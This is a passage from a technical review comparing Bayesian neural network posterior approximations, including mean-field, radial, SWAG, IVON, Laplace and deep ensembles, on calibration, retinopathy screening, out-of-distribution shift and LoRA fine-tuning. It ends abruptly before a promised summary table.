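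For example, suppose three hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, and their output weights are $s$, $-2s$ and $s$, where $s$ is standard Gaussian. The standard deviation of the output is 0 at $x = -1$, 1 at $x = 0$, and 0 at $x = 1$, which is right if there are precise observations at −1 and 1 only. With independent weights of the same variances, the standard deviations are 0, 1 and 2.8. The correlated distribution covers only a line in weight space, but it correctly represents the uncertainty between the observations, which no full-support distribution with independent weights can do even approximately.

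Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, reply that the problem belongs to shallow networks. In a deeper network, the signal passes through products of weights, and these can be correlated even when the weights are not. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(ab, ac) = \mathrm{Var}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[c]$$

"Liberty or Depth" proves that in a linear network, three layers of independent weights are enough for any two entries of the product of the weight matrices to be correlated. It also proves that with two hidden layers and enough units, a network with independent weights can approximate almost any predictive distribution as closely as desired.

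They then used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights on a simple two-class problem. For a single mode, they compared the best Gaussian with independent weights to the best Gaussian with arbitrary correlations. The independent Gaussian fit noticeably worse in shallow networks, but the gap shrank rapidly with depth.

Their evidence from large networks is mixed. They cite ImageNet results for SWAG with and without correlations and conclude that the two perform similarly. For a 152-layer network, accuracy was similar, at 79.1% with correlations and 80.0% without, but the ECE was 0.028 with correlations and 0.057 without, a substantial difference for a method meant to estimate uncertainty.

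The theorems don't conflict. Foong and colleagues prove that networks with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance functions, and Farquhar, Smith and Gal accept their result for shallow networks. It is still unknown whether training finds the good posteriors, and Farquhar, Smith and Gal acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that it does.

Foong and colleagues trained networks of several depths on two clusters of points and compared the predictions with exact inference in an infinitely wide network. Between the clusters, the exact standard deviation was often about ten times that of MFVI or MC dropout, and extra layers didn't help. Even when they started from weights that gave high uncertainty in the gap, optimising the evidence lower bound removed it, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

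This can make the uncertainty worse than useless. In one test, Foong and colleagues let each method choose 50 training examples from a dataset on ship engines, always taking the one with the most uncertain prediction. The errors below are on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1:

| Method | Error with chosen examples | Error with random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
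| MFVI, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| MFVI, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, MFVI ignored whole clusters of examples that lay between others. Adding layers removed most of the harm, but choosing examples still brought no benefit. These results show that a more expressive family of posteriors isn't enough if the training objective leads away from its best members. They come from small regression problems, so they don't show how large classifiers behave.

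### Variational training at scale

For years, MFVI struggled to match ordinary training on large networks. Shen and colleagues changed this with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which still fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. At each step it draws a network $w$ from the current Gaussian, computes the ordinary gradient $g$, and uses it to estimate the curvature:

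$$\hat h = g \odot \frac{w - \mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda (h + \delta)}}$$

On a quadratic loss the gradient contains the curvature times $w - \mu$, so $\hat h$ equals the curvature on average. A running average of these estimates gives $h$, which sets both the posterior's width and the size of the next step. $\delta$ is the weight decay, and $\lambda$ is usually the number of training examples. The method needs nearly the same amount of computation as Adam, a standard optimiser. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains that an earlier version needed a separate curvature calculation for each example.

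The formula also keeps the widths small. If $h$ is zero, the width equals the prior's, $1/\sqrt{\lambda\delta}$. With ImageNet's 1.2 million images and a weight decay of 0.0001, this is 0.09, well below the 0.3 at which Farquhar and colleagues saw gradients explode. IVON thus uses something like the tight prior that they had not seen anyone try, although its width depends on the amount of data and not on $D$.

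Shen and colleagues trained a 50-layer image network on ImageNet with these results:

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) | 75.2% | 0.066 | 1.018 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 76.6% | 0.038 | 0.917 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.035 | 0.884 |
| IVON, average of 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.022 | 0.869 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from training with noise, since the network at the Gaussian's mean already has it. Averaging over the Gaussian mainly improves calibration.

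IVON was also used to train language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch, the largest with 773 million parameters. That model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word fragment, was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. Averaging over samples lowered it further only when there were more than eight. In a small regression example, IVON's uncertainty rose between clusters of data, so approximations that treat weights as independent don't always fail there. IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, the rescaling that also complicates SWAG.

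### Language models

Most recent work on larger language models makes only a small part of the network random. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 3,000 by 3,000 and the correction has rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together contain 48,000 numbers, compared with 9 million in $W_0$. A Gaussian over $A$ and $B$ has full support over the adapter but not over the model's weights.

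Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, used IVON to fine-tune a language model with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B. They compared it with Laplace approximations and with BLoB, a variational method that makes only one of the two adapter matrices random. The table gives averages over six sets of reasoning questions, with ECE in percentage points:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
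|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, no distribution | 79.5% | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 79.2% | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 76.4% | 19.9 | 0.69 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4% | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON, 10 samples | 80.7% | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON was the most accurate, but BLoB and the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation were better calibrated. The two Laplace versions start from the same trained networks, so the large gap between them shows how much the treatment of correlations can matter.

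Cong and colleagues also set the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variance to zero after training. This visibly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, so the Gaussian's large variance in those weights seems to have done more harm than good. The removed weights no longer vary between samples, so the final distribution doesn't have full support even over the adapter.

Later methods have been tested on larger models, and some restrict the randomness further. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports better NLL and strong calibration on shifted data, with competitive accuracy, in tests that included models with 14 and 30 billion parameters. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) makes only the last layer random, so each prediction needs one pass through the main network and several passes through that layer, which take little compute.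 It reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) places a small square matrix inside each adapter and applies a Laplace approximation only to that matrix. At rank 8, each adapted layer has 64 random numbers, few enough to model their correlations.

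## The retinal-image tests of the claim

Farquhar and colleagues tested their claim about overconfidence on one large task, detecting diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. Their full-support radial posterior diagnosed the disease better than MC dropout and was better calibrated than both MC dropout and deep ensembles. In a later, larger benchmark on nearly the same task, both of these discrete methods did much better than the radial posterior on ordinary test images.

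### The task

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Experts graded each retinal photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). The network has to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4, at which the patient needs to see a doctor. Some photographs have camera artefacts, and some of the labels are wrong.

The studies refer the most uncertain images to a doctor and mostly score predictions on the rest by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUCs below are percentages, so random guessing gives 50. If the uncertainty estimates are useful, the AUC should rise as more images go to the doctor.

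Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on this task in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. They trained nine networks of about 2.5 million parameters for each method. Without referral, MC dropout, deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference (MFVI) all had an AUC of about 82. With half the images referred, MC dropout reached 87.8, deep ensembles 87.2 and MFVI 86.6. These gaps are small, given standard errors of about 1, but the accuracies were further apart, at 91.3%, 89.9% and 88.1% in the same order.

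Filos and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs from India, taken of different patients with different cameras. With half of these referred, MC dropout scored 79.9, deep ensembles 80.8 and MFVI 77.8, with smaller standard errors. MFVI, the only one of the three with full support, therefore gave the least useful uncertainty on both sets of images.

### The radial posterior's results

Farquhar and colleagues used a larger network, VGG-16, with about 15 million parameters. The Bayesian versions had fewer channels per layer, because each weight needs both a mean and a width. An automated search with ten runs chose the settings for each method. The table gives the AUC at three referral rates:

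| Method | Support | Parameters | No referral | 10% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Discrete | 15 million | 93.0 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| MFVI | Full | 15 million | 63.6 | 63.5 | 62.6 |
| MFVI, kept narrow | Full | 15 million | 93.9 | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| Radial | Full | 15 million | 94.3 | 95.3 | 96.8 |
| Deep ensemble of three | Discrete | 45 million | 93.9 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
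| Radial ensemble of three | Full | 45 million | 94.5 | 97.9 | 98.1 |

A single radial network beat MC dropout at every referral rate. The deep ensemble did better than the single radial network once some images were referred to a doctor, but it had three times as many parameters. With equal numbers of parameters, the radial ensemble outperformed the deep ensemble.

The paper's calibration plot supports the original claim more directly. MC dropout and deep ensembles, both discrete methods, were overconfident on this task, while the radial network's predicted probabilities nearly matched the observed frequencies. However, the plot does not show that discreteness caused the overconfidence.

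The table shows that full support isn't enough. Ordinary MFVI has full support but was only slightly better than guessing. The version whose posterior was kept narrow by early stopping is close to a single deterministic network, yet it almost matched the radial posterior.

The results are also less precise than they look. The paper gives standard errors of about 0.04 points for the AUCs without referral, from 100 random resamples of the 10,000 test images. A standard formula gives about 0.4 points for a test set of this size with a fifth of the eyes diseased. The paper may have divided the spread by the square root of the number of resamples, which would make the errors ten times too small. If so, the 0.4-point gap between the radial network and the deep ensemble without referral could easily be chance, although testing both on the same images makes the difference somewhat more precise than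 either score. Neither estimate of the error includes the variation from retraining the networks.

### The RETINA benchmark

Band and colleagues extended the work of Filos and colleagues into the RETINA benchmark. They used a ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many parameters as the earlier networks, and tried more than 400 combinations of settings across the methods. For each chosen combination, they trained six networks and built ensembles of three from them. For every method with random weights, they averaged over five sampled networks per trained model.

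The table shows results for networks trained on American photographs. The last column measures how well a method's uncertainty separates Indian photographs from American ones.

| Method | Support | AUC, American images | ECE, American images | AUC, Indian images, 70% referred | ECE, Indian images | OOD detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | One atom | 87.4 | 0.10 | 55.4 | 0.13 | 37.6 |
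| MC dropout | Discrete | 91.4 | 0.03 | 65.3 | 0.09 | 37.6 |
| Deep ensemble | Discrete | 90.3 | 0.06 | 67.4 | 0.08 | 41.7 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | Low-dimensional | 89.5 | 0.05 | 92.4 | 0.06 | 48.9 |
| MFVI | Full | 83.3 | 0.11 | 93.0 | 0.13 | 51.2 |
| MFVI ensemble | Full | 85.4 | 0.06 | 94.2 | 0.06 | 52.4 |
| Radial | Full | 83.2 | 0.09 | 66.4 | 0.14 | 39.2 |
| Radial ensemble | Full | 84.9 | 0.06 | 60.9 | 0.10 | 36.5 |

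On American images, the full-support methods diagnosed the disease worse than a single ordinary network. MC dropout had the lowest calibration error in the table, and the radial network's error was three times as high. The radial network classified only 74.2% of these images correctly, less than the 80.8% achieved by labeling every eye healthy.

The benchmark's class weighting complicates its calibration results. Band and colleagues gave the rarer diseased images more weight in the training loss, so that the two classes counted about equally. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would multiply the odds of disease by about 4.1, so it would report a risk of 51% for an eye whose true risk was 20%. Methods may differ in calibration partly because the weighting shifts their predictions by different amounts.

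The order of the methods changed sharply on the Indian images. Before referral, the deep ensemble had an AUC of 94.2 and the MFVI ensemble 93.2. With 70% of the images referred, the deep ensemble fell to 67.4, but the MFVI ensemble rose slightly to 94.2. Referral based on the deep ensemble's uncertainty thus removed many images that the ensemble ranked well and kept many that it ranked badly. Band and colleagues also resampled the Indian images to match the American mix of grades, but this hardly changed the order of the methods.

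The accuracies were much closer. Of the roughly 880 Indian images left after referral, the deep ensemble misclassified about 87 and the MFVI ensemble about 53. AUC can fall much further than accuracy if most of the remaining images belong to one class, because each badly ranked image from the smaller class counts heavily. The deep ensemble's AUC also had a standard error of 7.3 points, which is probably too low because two ensembles of three drawn from the same six networks share 1.5 members on average.

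An OOD score below 50 means that a method was typically more certain about the Indian photographs than about the American ones. Even the MFVI ensemble scored only 52.4, so its uncertainty barely distinguished the two sets. Its advantage was that its uncertainty better indicated which of the Indian images it was likely to get wrong.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) results give the overconfidence claim some support. A program that gave every image a 50% risk would score 0.69 nats. On the Indian images, the deep ensemble scored 1.60 and MC dropout 1.07, although both classified about 87% of them correctly, so they must have made some errors with high confidence. The MFVI ensemble scored 0.72, but a single MFVI network scored 1.26, worse than MC dropout.

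A different kind of shift favoured MC dropout. Band and colleagues trained networks without any images of grades 3 and 4, then tested them on those grades:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, 50% referred | OOD detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 86.4% | 0.06 | 99.5% | 34.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 0.15 | 89.8% | 56.8 |
| MFVI ensemble | 73.5% | 0.10 | 87.4% | 60.4 |
| Radial ensemble | 54.4% | 0.15 | 58.0% | 79.7 |

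The radial ensemble was best at telling these severe cases apart from the others and worst at diagnosing them. MC dropout had the lowest OOD score because it was usually confident that the severe cases were diseased, and it was usually right. A high OOD score is therefore not always a good sign. Severe cases are new to the network but have many of the same features as moderate ones, in stronger form.

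### Possible reasons for the reversal

The radial posterior and MFVI both did much worse in the benchmark than in the 2020 paper. Without referral, the radial posterior's AUC fell from 94.3 to 83.2, and MFVI's fell from 93.9 (for the narrow version) to 83.3. MC dropout lost only 1.6 points and the deep ensemble 3.6. An explanation that applies only to the radial posterior would not account for MFVI's similar drop.

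In a note added to their paper, Farquhar and colleagues say they used a slightly different version of the data from the public benchmark, and acknowledge that in later benchmarking radial networks "do not perform quite as well as we found originally". They had 44,594 training images, 27% more than the 35,126 in RETINA, and prepared the images differently. Harder data could lower every score, but to explain the results it would have to harm the full-support methods several times as much as the others.

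Image preparation can greatly affect the Indian results. RETINA subtracts the local average colour from each photograph, and a setting controls how local that average is. When Band and colleagues changed this setting from 30 to 20, the deep ensemble's AUC with 70% of the Indian images referred rose from 67.4 to 82.2. This closed more than half of its gap to the MFVI ensemble, although its support had not changed.

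ResNet-50 has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and VGG-16 does not. Farquhar suggests in the 2022 thesis that these connections may reduce the gradient noise that the radial posterior was meant to fix. This could explain why the radial posterior lost its advantage over MFVI, but not why both performed so much worse than MC dropout.

Farquhar also admits that the original experiments may have overestimated the radial posterior. All the methods had the same tuning budget, but he writes that "I wanted my method to perform better" and that this may have influenced decisions about the experiments. He says the opposite is also possible, because researchers have spent countless hours finding tricks that make MFVI work, and the radial posterior might benefit from similar effort.

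The benchmark gives direct evidence that tuning matters. Band and colleagues at first chose each method's settings by its AUC on American images. They then chose them again using a mixture of American and Indian images, still without training on any Indian ones. The table shows the AUC on the Indian test images, averaged over all referral rates:

| Ensemble | Settings chosen on American images | Settings chosen on both |
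|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| MC dropout | 79.4 | 86.9 |
| Rank-1 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| MFVI | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Radial | 76.2 | 95.3 |

The radial ensemble's calibration error on the Indian images fell from 0.10, the highest of any method, to 0.03, the lowest. On the American images, its AUC was still only 84.8, compared with 90.6 for the deep ensemble. So the choice of settings largely explains the poor calibration on the Indian images, but not the low AUC on the American images.

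Memory limits may also have hurt the full-support methods. Band and colleagues could use only one sampled network per training step if they wanted reasonably large batches, while Farquhar reports using several in the original experiments. Fewer samples make the gradients noisier, which is the problem MFVI already has in large networks.

In the benchmark, Band and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL divergence and moved the prior's mean along with the posterior's, so the KL term penalised only the widths. Farquhar criticises the code library that contains the benchmark for these practices. In that library, the KL term had between 0.5% and 45% of its proper weight during training. The resulting distribution still has full support, but it is no longer the best approximation to the posterior under a fixed prior. However, a weaker KL term usually makes large networks easier to train, so it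 probably did not cause MFVI's low AUC on American images.

Band and colleagues describe the radial posterior as the same distribution as MFVI with a different gradient estimator. This is wrong, since the radial posterior is far narrower than the Gaussian for the same $\sigma$. If their code had also used the Gaussian formula for the KL term, training would have pushed the radial posterior towards widths so small that its samples were almost identical. However, the mistake may be only in the wording, because they give the correct sampling formula and thank Farquhar for contributing to the radial implementation.

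Given the tuning results, the choice of settings is the best-supported explanation for the results on the Indian images. The sources do not single out a cause for the results on the American images. An experiment that changed the data, the architecture and the training procedure one at a time could identify one.

### How much depends on support

Neither the 2020 paper nor the benchmark compares two methods that differ only in support. Full-support methods had both the best and worst scores in the 2020 paper. In the benchmark, with the original settings and 70% of the Indian images referred, the best and worst ensembles also had full support. The rank-1 ensemble has only low-dimensional support, but it did nearly as well as the MFVI ensemble in that test.

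The MFVI ensemble's success on the Indian images is the best evidence here for a full-support method, but that success can't depend on giving every region of weight space positive probability. The ensemble averaged predictions from 15 sampled networks, five for each member, and a stored set of 15 such networks, which has discrete support, would have predicted about as well. The number of networks doesn't explain the result either, because the MC dropout ensemble also averaged predictions from 15 networks and its AUC with 70% referred was only 62.3. The success must have come from the particular networks that MFVI training produced, or from how they differed from each other.

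Testing an MFVI network with its weights fixed at their means could separate these two possibilities. Filos and colleagues ran the equivalent test for MC dropout by turning off the random switches in their trained networks at test time. With half of the American images referred, accuracy was 86.1% with the switches off and 91.3% with predictions averaged over 100 random masks. The trained weights were the same, so the improvement came from averaging over a distribution with discrete support.

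## Calibration and out-of-distribution results on wider benchmarks

For several years, the main reference on calibration under shift was the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. Deep ensembles, which have discrete support, did best, and variational inference with a full-support Gaussian did worst. Later benchmarks cover many more methods, and neither kind of support consistently performs better in them.

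### Corrupted images and real-world shifts

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) compared deep ensembles with MC dropout, SWAG, last-layer Laplace approximations and several variational methods, including an early version of IVON. They also built an ensemble of each method, as MultiSWAG does for SWAG. Their data included CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world distribution shifts. One task is to identify animals in photographs from cameras at new locations, and another is to classify land use in satellite images from later years.

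They measured calibration with a signed version of the ECE:

$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right)$$

The sum equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence, so it is negative when the model is overconfident and positive when it is underconfident. Errors in different bins can cancel, but Seligmann and colleagues found that the absolute value of the signed error was usually close to the ordinary ECE.

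The table shows their results for a small residual network on clean CIFAR-10 images and on the most heavily corrupted ones:

| Method | Support | Signed error, clean | Signed error, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted | NLL, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | One atom | −0.045 | −0.217 | 68.9% | 1.49 |
| Deep ensemble | Discrete | 0.003 | −0.075 | 73.3% | 0.94 |
| MC dropout | Discrete | 0.007 | −0.141 | 62.9% | 1.31 |
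| Last-layer Laplace | Low-dimensional | −0.040 | −0.203 | 69.0% | 1.43 |
| MFVI | Full | −0.046 | −0.268 | 58.4% | 2.41 |
| IVON | Full | 0.024 | −0.086 | 61.7% | 1.20 |
| SWAG | Full | 0.042 | −0.012 | 69.6% | 0.93 |
| SWAG ensemble | Full | 0.099 | 0.082 | 72.8% | 0.84 |

On the corrupted images, full-support methods had both the smallest calibration error (SWAG) and the largest (MFVI). MFVI and IVON use the same family of distributions, so the large difference between them must come from the optimiser, the prior and the other training settings.

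SWAG's good calibration on corrupted images is partly due to its underconfidence on clean ones. Its signed error on corrupted images is 0.063 higher than the deep ensemble's, but 0.039 of that gap is already there on clean images. The remaining 0.024 arises because SWAG's confidence follows the drop in accuracy more closely.

Ensembling almost always made predictions less confident. This helped where the single networks were overconfident but could hurt where they were not, as with SWAG on clean CIFAR-10. On the animal photographs, ensembling changed the signed error from −0.140 to −0.015 for ordinary networks and from −0.052 to +0.046 for last-layer Laplace.

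Adding a Gaussian to each member of an ensemble made much less difference than using several members. On the satellite images, a single network had a signed error of −0.353 and an accuracy of 51.8%. A deep ensemble had −0.128 and 56.9%, and a SWAG ensemble had −0.124 and 57.0%. On the animal photographs, the SWAG ensemble was one percentage point more accurate than the deep ensemble but slightly more overconfident.

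One WILDS task is a regression problem, in which models estimate the wealth of an area in Africa from satellite images. All the methods gave intervals that were too narrow. A rank-1 method with five components, which has low-dimensional support, was the best calibrated. An ensemble trained to push its members' weights apart was also slightly better calibrated than an ordinary deep ensemble, although both have discrete support.

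### Adding a distribution around each ensemble member

Benchmarks that compare different methods vary the training, accuracy and support at once. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of support, because it starts from trained networks and adds a distribution around each one.

The researchers trained each type of network 30 times from different random starts, then combined random selections of these networks into ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members. They trained image networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10 and only the smaller size on CIFAR-100. They also trained a small language model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and a network to predict the energies of molecules (QM9).

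They widened the point masses in three ways: last-layer Laplace, SWAG, and a normalising flow. SWAG needs some extra training. The flow is a learned transformation of the weights that turns the last-layer Gaussian into a more flexible distribution.

Each widened ensemble averaged 200 sampled networks, however many members it had. A plain ensemble of $K$ members averaged only $K$. The table shows how the comparison changed with ensemble size on CIFAR-100:

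| Members | Plain: NLL | Plain: ECE | Last-layer Laplace: NLL | Last-layer Laplace: ECE | SWAG: NLL | SWAG: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.066 | 0.997 | 0.025 | 0.960 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.019 | 0.884 | 0.032 | 0.863 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.034 | 0.813 | 0.064 | 0.802 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.044 | 0.792 | 0.077 | 0.782 | 0.073 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.049 | 0.779 | 0.082 | 0.772 | 0.079 |

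For a single network, SWAG's added width clearly helped, cutting calibration error by more than two thirds. With five members, the plain ensemble had slightly better NLL and much better calibration than the SWAG ensemble. With twenty members, it was clearly better on both, although it averaged a tenth as many networks.

The rising calibration errors fit the underconfidence that comes from averaging calibrated members. The individual Laplace networks were right 73.5% of the time, and the ensemble of twenty was right 79.2% of the time. If the individual networks were perfectly calibrated, the ensemble's mean confidence could be at most 73.5%, at least 5.7 points below its accuracy. The measured calibration error was 8.2 points. The normalising flow had the lowest ECE for single networks, 0.013, but the highest for ensembles of twenty, 0.103.

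SWAG also moves each network, because it centres the Gaussian on the average of the weights during the extra training. To separate this from the effect of the width, the researchers also tested ensembles of point networks placed at such averages. Here is the NLL with twenty members on every task:

| Task | Plain ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | SWAG averages only | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
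| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.127 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.754 | 0.772 |
| Film reviews | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.420 | 0.397 |
| Molecules | −3.356 | −3.355 | −3.424 | −3.382 |

(The molecule scores are negative because they use probability densities, which can exceed 1.)

The last two columns come closest to a direct test of discrete against full support. The point networks did better on three tasks and the full-support Gaussians on two. The test is imperfect because the researchers chose the learning rate separately for the two versions, so the averages can differ. For single networks, SWAG beat the averages alone on every image and text task. Whether the Gaussians' extra width helps therefore depends on how much the ensemble's members already disagree.

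The reported standard errors for the large ensembles are too small because the ensembles are far from independent. Two random selections of 20 networks from the same 30 share about 13 on average. But the plain and Laplace ensembles come from the same trained networks, so the differences between them are more reliable than either score alone. The researchers repeated the Laplace comparison on networks with a different kind of internal normalisation, and the plain ensembles of 20 again had better NLL and ECE.

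The widened ensembles were generally better than plain ensembles at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones (OOD detection), though the paper describes their advantage as very small with ten or twenty members. The best approximation for detection depended on the dataset and the network. On the molecules, ensembles of SWAG averages without added width did better than SWAG ensembles, so the gain over plain ensembles there probably came from moving the networks to those averages.

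Better detection usually came with worse predictions on familiar data. On CIFAR-100, the three kinds of widened ensemble with twenty members had NLLs 0.017 to 0.050 higher than the plain ensemble's. Someone who mainly wants to flag unfamiliar images might accept that, but the better detection may not justify the tuning these methods need.

### Why the extra width stops helping

The paper rules out some simple explanations. Drawing more samples didn't help, since the scores had levelled off by 200 samples. Weighting the members unequally didn't help either, because the weights that predicted best on validation data were almost exactly equal.

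In the most informative test, the researchers shrank the Gaussians by multiplying every covariance matrix by a number $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the standard deviations are about 32 times smaller, and the ensemble behaves almost like one made of point masses. Some shrinkage improved the predictions in nearly every case on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width could beat both the original width and a plain ensemble, most clearly with five or ten members.

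A SWAG ensemble has full support at every one of these values of $\lambda$, so only the width can explain the changes.

The likely cause is how the researchers chose the widths. They tuned each approximation to make a single network predict well on validation data, which also tends to calibrate that network. Averaging then adds the disagreement between members to the width around each one, and the total is too large. The paper suggests tuning the members jointly instead, which resembles how Heiss and colleagues fit two constants to a finished ensemble. The paper also lists other possible causes, including unsuitable priors and crude approximations.

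An approximate posterior alone determines little about calibration, as a further result on CIFAR-10 shows. The researchers chose the width of a last-layer Laplace approximation by sampling networks. Predicting by sampling then gave an ECE of 0.018, while applying the probit formula to the same Gaussian gave 0.146. When they used the probit formula both to choose the width and to predict, the ECE fell to 0.016. The tuned width evidently compensated for errors in the prediction method, so it wasn't purely an estimate of uncertainty about the weights.

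### Energies of atoms and molecules

Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the radial posterior on a very different problem, predicting the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Their networks replace computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculations and are tiny, with two hidden layers of 15 units for each chemical element.

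They compared a deep ensemble of five with single mean-field and radial posteriors, each sampled 20 times per prediction. One dataset contains 7,815 titanium dioxide structures, and the other contains 7,165 small organic molecules. For titanium dioxide, they trained on either the full training data or about a fifth of it. The calibration error below is the typical gap between an interval's confidence level and the share of true values that fall inside it. The last column gives the rank correlation between the predicted uncertainty and the actual error.

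| Data | Method | Mean error (meV per atom) | Calibration error | NLL | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, full | Deep ensemble | 6 | 0.10 | −4.2 | 0.30 |
| | Mean-field | 21 | 0.13 | −2.9 | 0.34 |
| | Radial | 21 | 0.06 | −2.2 | 0.13 |
| Titanium dioxide, a fifth | Deep ensemble | 35 | 0.20 | −3.3 | 0.45 |
| | Mean-field | 54 | 0.27 | −0.5 | 0.28 |
| | Radial | 77 | 0.05 | 58 | 0.19 |
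| Organic molecules | Deep ensemble | 7.1 | 0.14 | −4.3 | 0.44 |
| | Mean-field | 7.7 | 0.15 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| | Radial | 7.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.11 |

The deep ensemble had the best NLL on all three. The radial posterior had the lowest calibration error on titanium dioxide and the highest on the organic molecules. It lost its lead on titanium dioxide when Farris and colleagues trained on energies alone, instead of on energies and the forces between atoms. Its calibration error with the full data rose from 0.06 to 0.19, while the ensemble's fell to 0.05.

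The radial posterior had the best calibration error with a fifth of the data, but a very poor NLL. A few extremely wrong predictions can raise the NLL sharply while barely changing the share of intervals that contain the true value. An error ten times the predicted standard deviation adds 50 nats to the NLL for that structure, but counts as one missed interval in the calibration error. Those rare confident errors could matter most to someone using such a network to run a simulation.

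Farris and colleagues did not use a separate out-of-distribution dataset. Their small training set represents some kinds of structure poorly, but this is a milder test.

### A single network with tuned confidence

*VOLTA* (2026) is an extreme case because it keeps only one setting of the weights. It compares each input's features with a learned prototype for every class, turns the similarities into probabilities and applies temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for ten other methods, including MC dropout and SWAG.

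This shows that one atom can give well-calibrated predictions on familiar data, but the comparison isn't a fair test of support. VOLTA used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the baselines were trained on CIFAR-10 images. The paper also describes temperature scaling for only one of the baselines. Its abstract mentions ensemble methods, but none of the ten baselines is a deep ensemble.

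A single network can also detect unfamiliar inputs well. In the ratings that Gillis and Trappenberg compiled from published benchmarks, methods that measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data match deep ensembles at OOD detection. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, gets the lowest rating because its members make nearly identical predictions. All of these methods have discrete support, so the type of support can't explain the differences in their ratings. The ratings are qualitative and combine studies with different data and networks.

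### Language models

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to recognise toxic comments. They scored it on the demographic group for which it was least accurate. In this test, ensembling brought no benefit:

| Method | Accuracy, worst group | Signed error, worst group | Signed error, all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0% | −0.353 | −0.012 |
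| Deep ensemble of four | 41.9% | −0.349 | −0.010 |
| MC dropout | 32.6% | −0.417 | 0.006 |
| Last-layer MFVI | 53.7% | −0.361 | −0.056 |
| SWAG | 44.8% | −0.184 | 0.152 |

SWAG, the only full-support method in the table, had the smallest calibration error on the worst group. But over all comments it was underconfident by 15 points, while a single network was almost perfectly calibrated. SWAG seems to have lowered its confidence nearly everywhere, including where the predictions were reliable. Last-layer MFVI was by far the most accurate method on the worst group, but it was as overconfident there as a single network.

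Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble failed because its members started from the same pretrained weights and ended up in the same mode. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* reports a result that fits this explanation. A plain ensemble of twenty film-review models, each trained from scratch, improved accuracy from 81.8% to 83.7% and NLL from 0.412 to 0.388. However, Seligmann and colleagues' image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights and worked well, so a shared start can't be the whole explanation.

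DistilBERT is tiny by current standards. Calibration can also vary widely within one type of support in larger models, as the gap between Cong and colleagues' two Laplace approximations shows.

### What the comparisons hold fixed

Most of these comparisons change more than the support. The table lists the pairs that come closest to isolating it, along with some typical benchmark comparisons:

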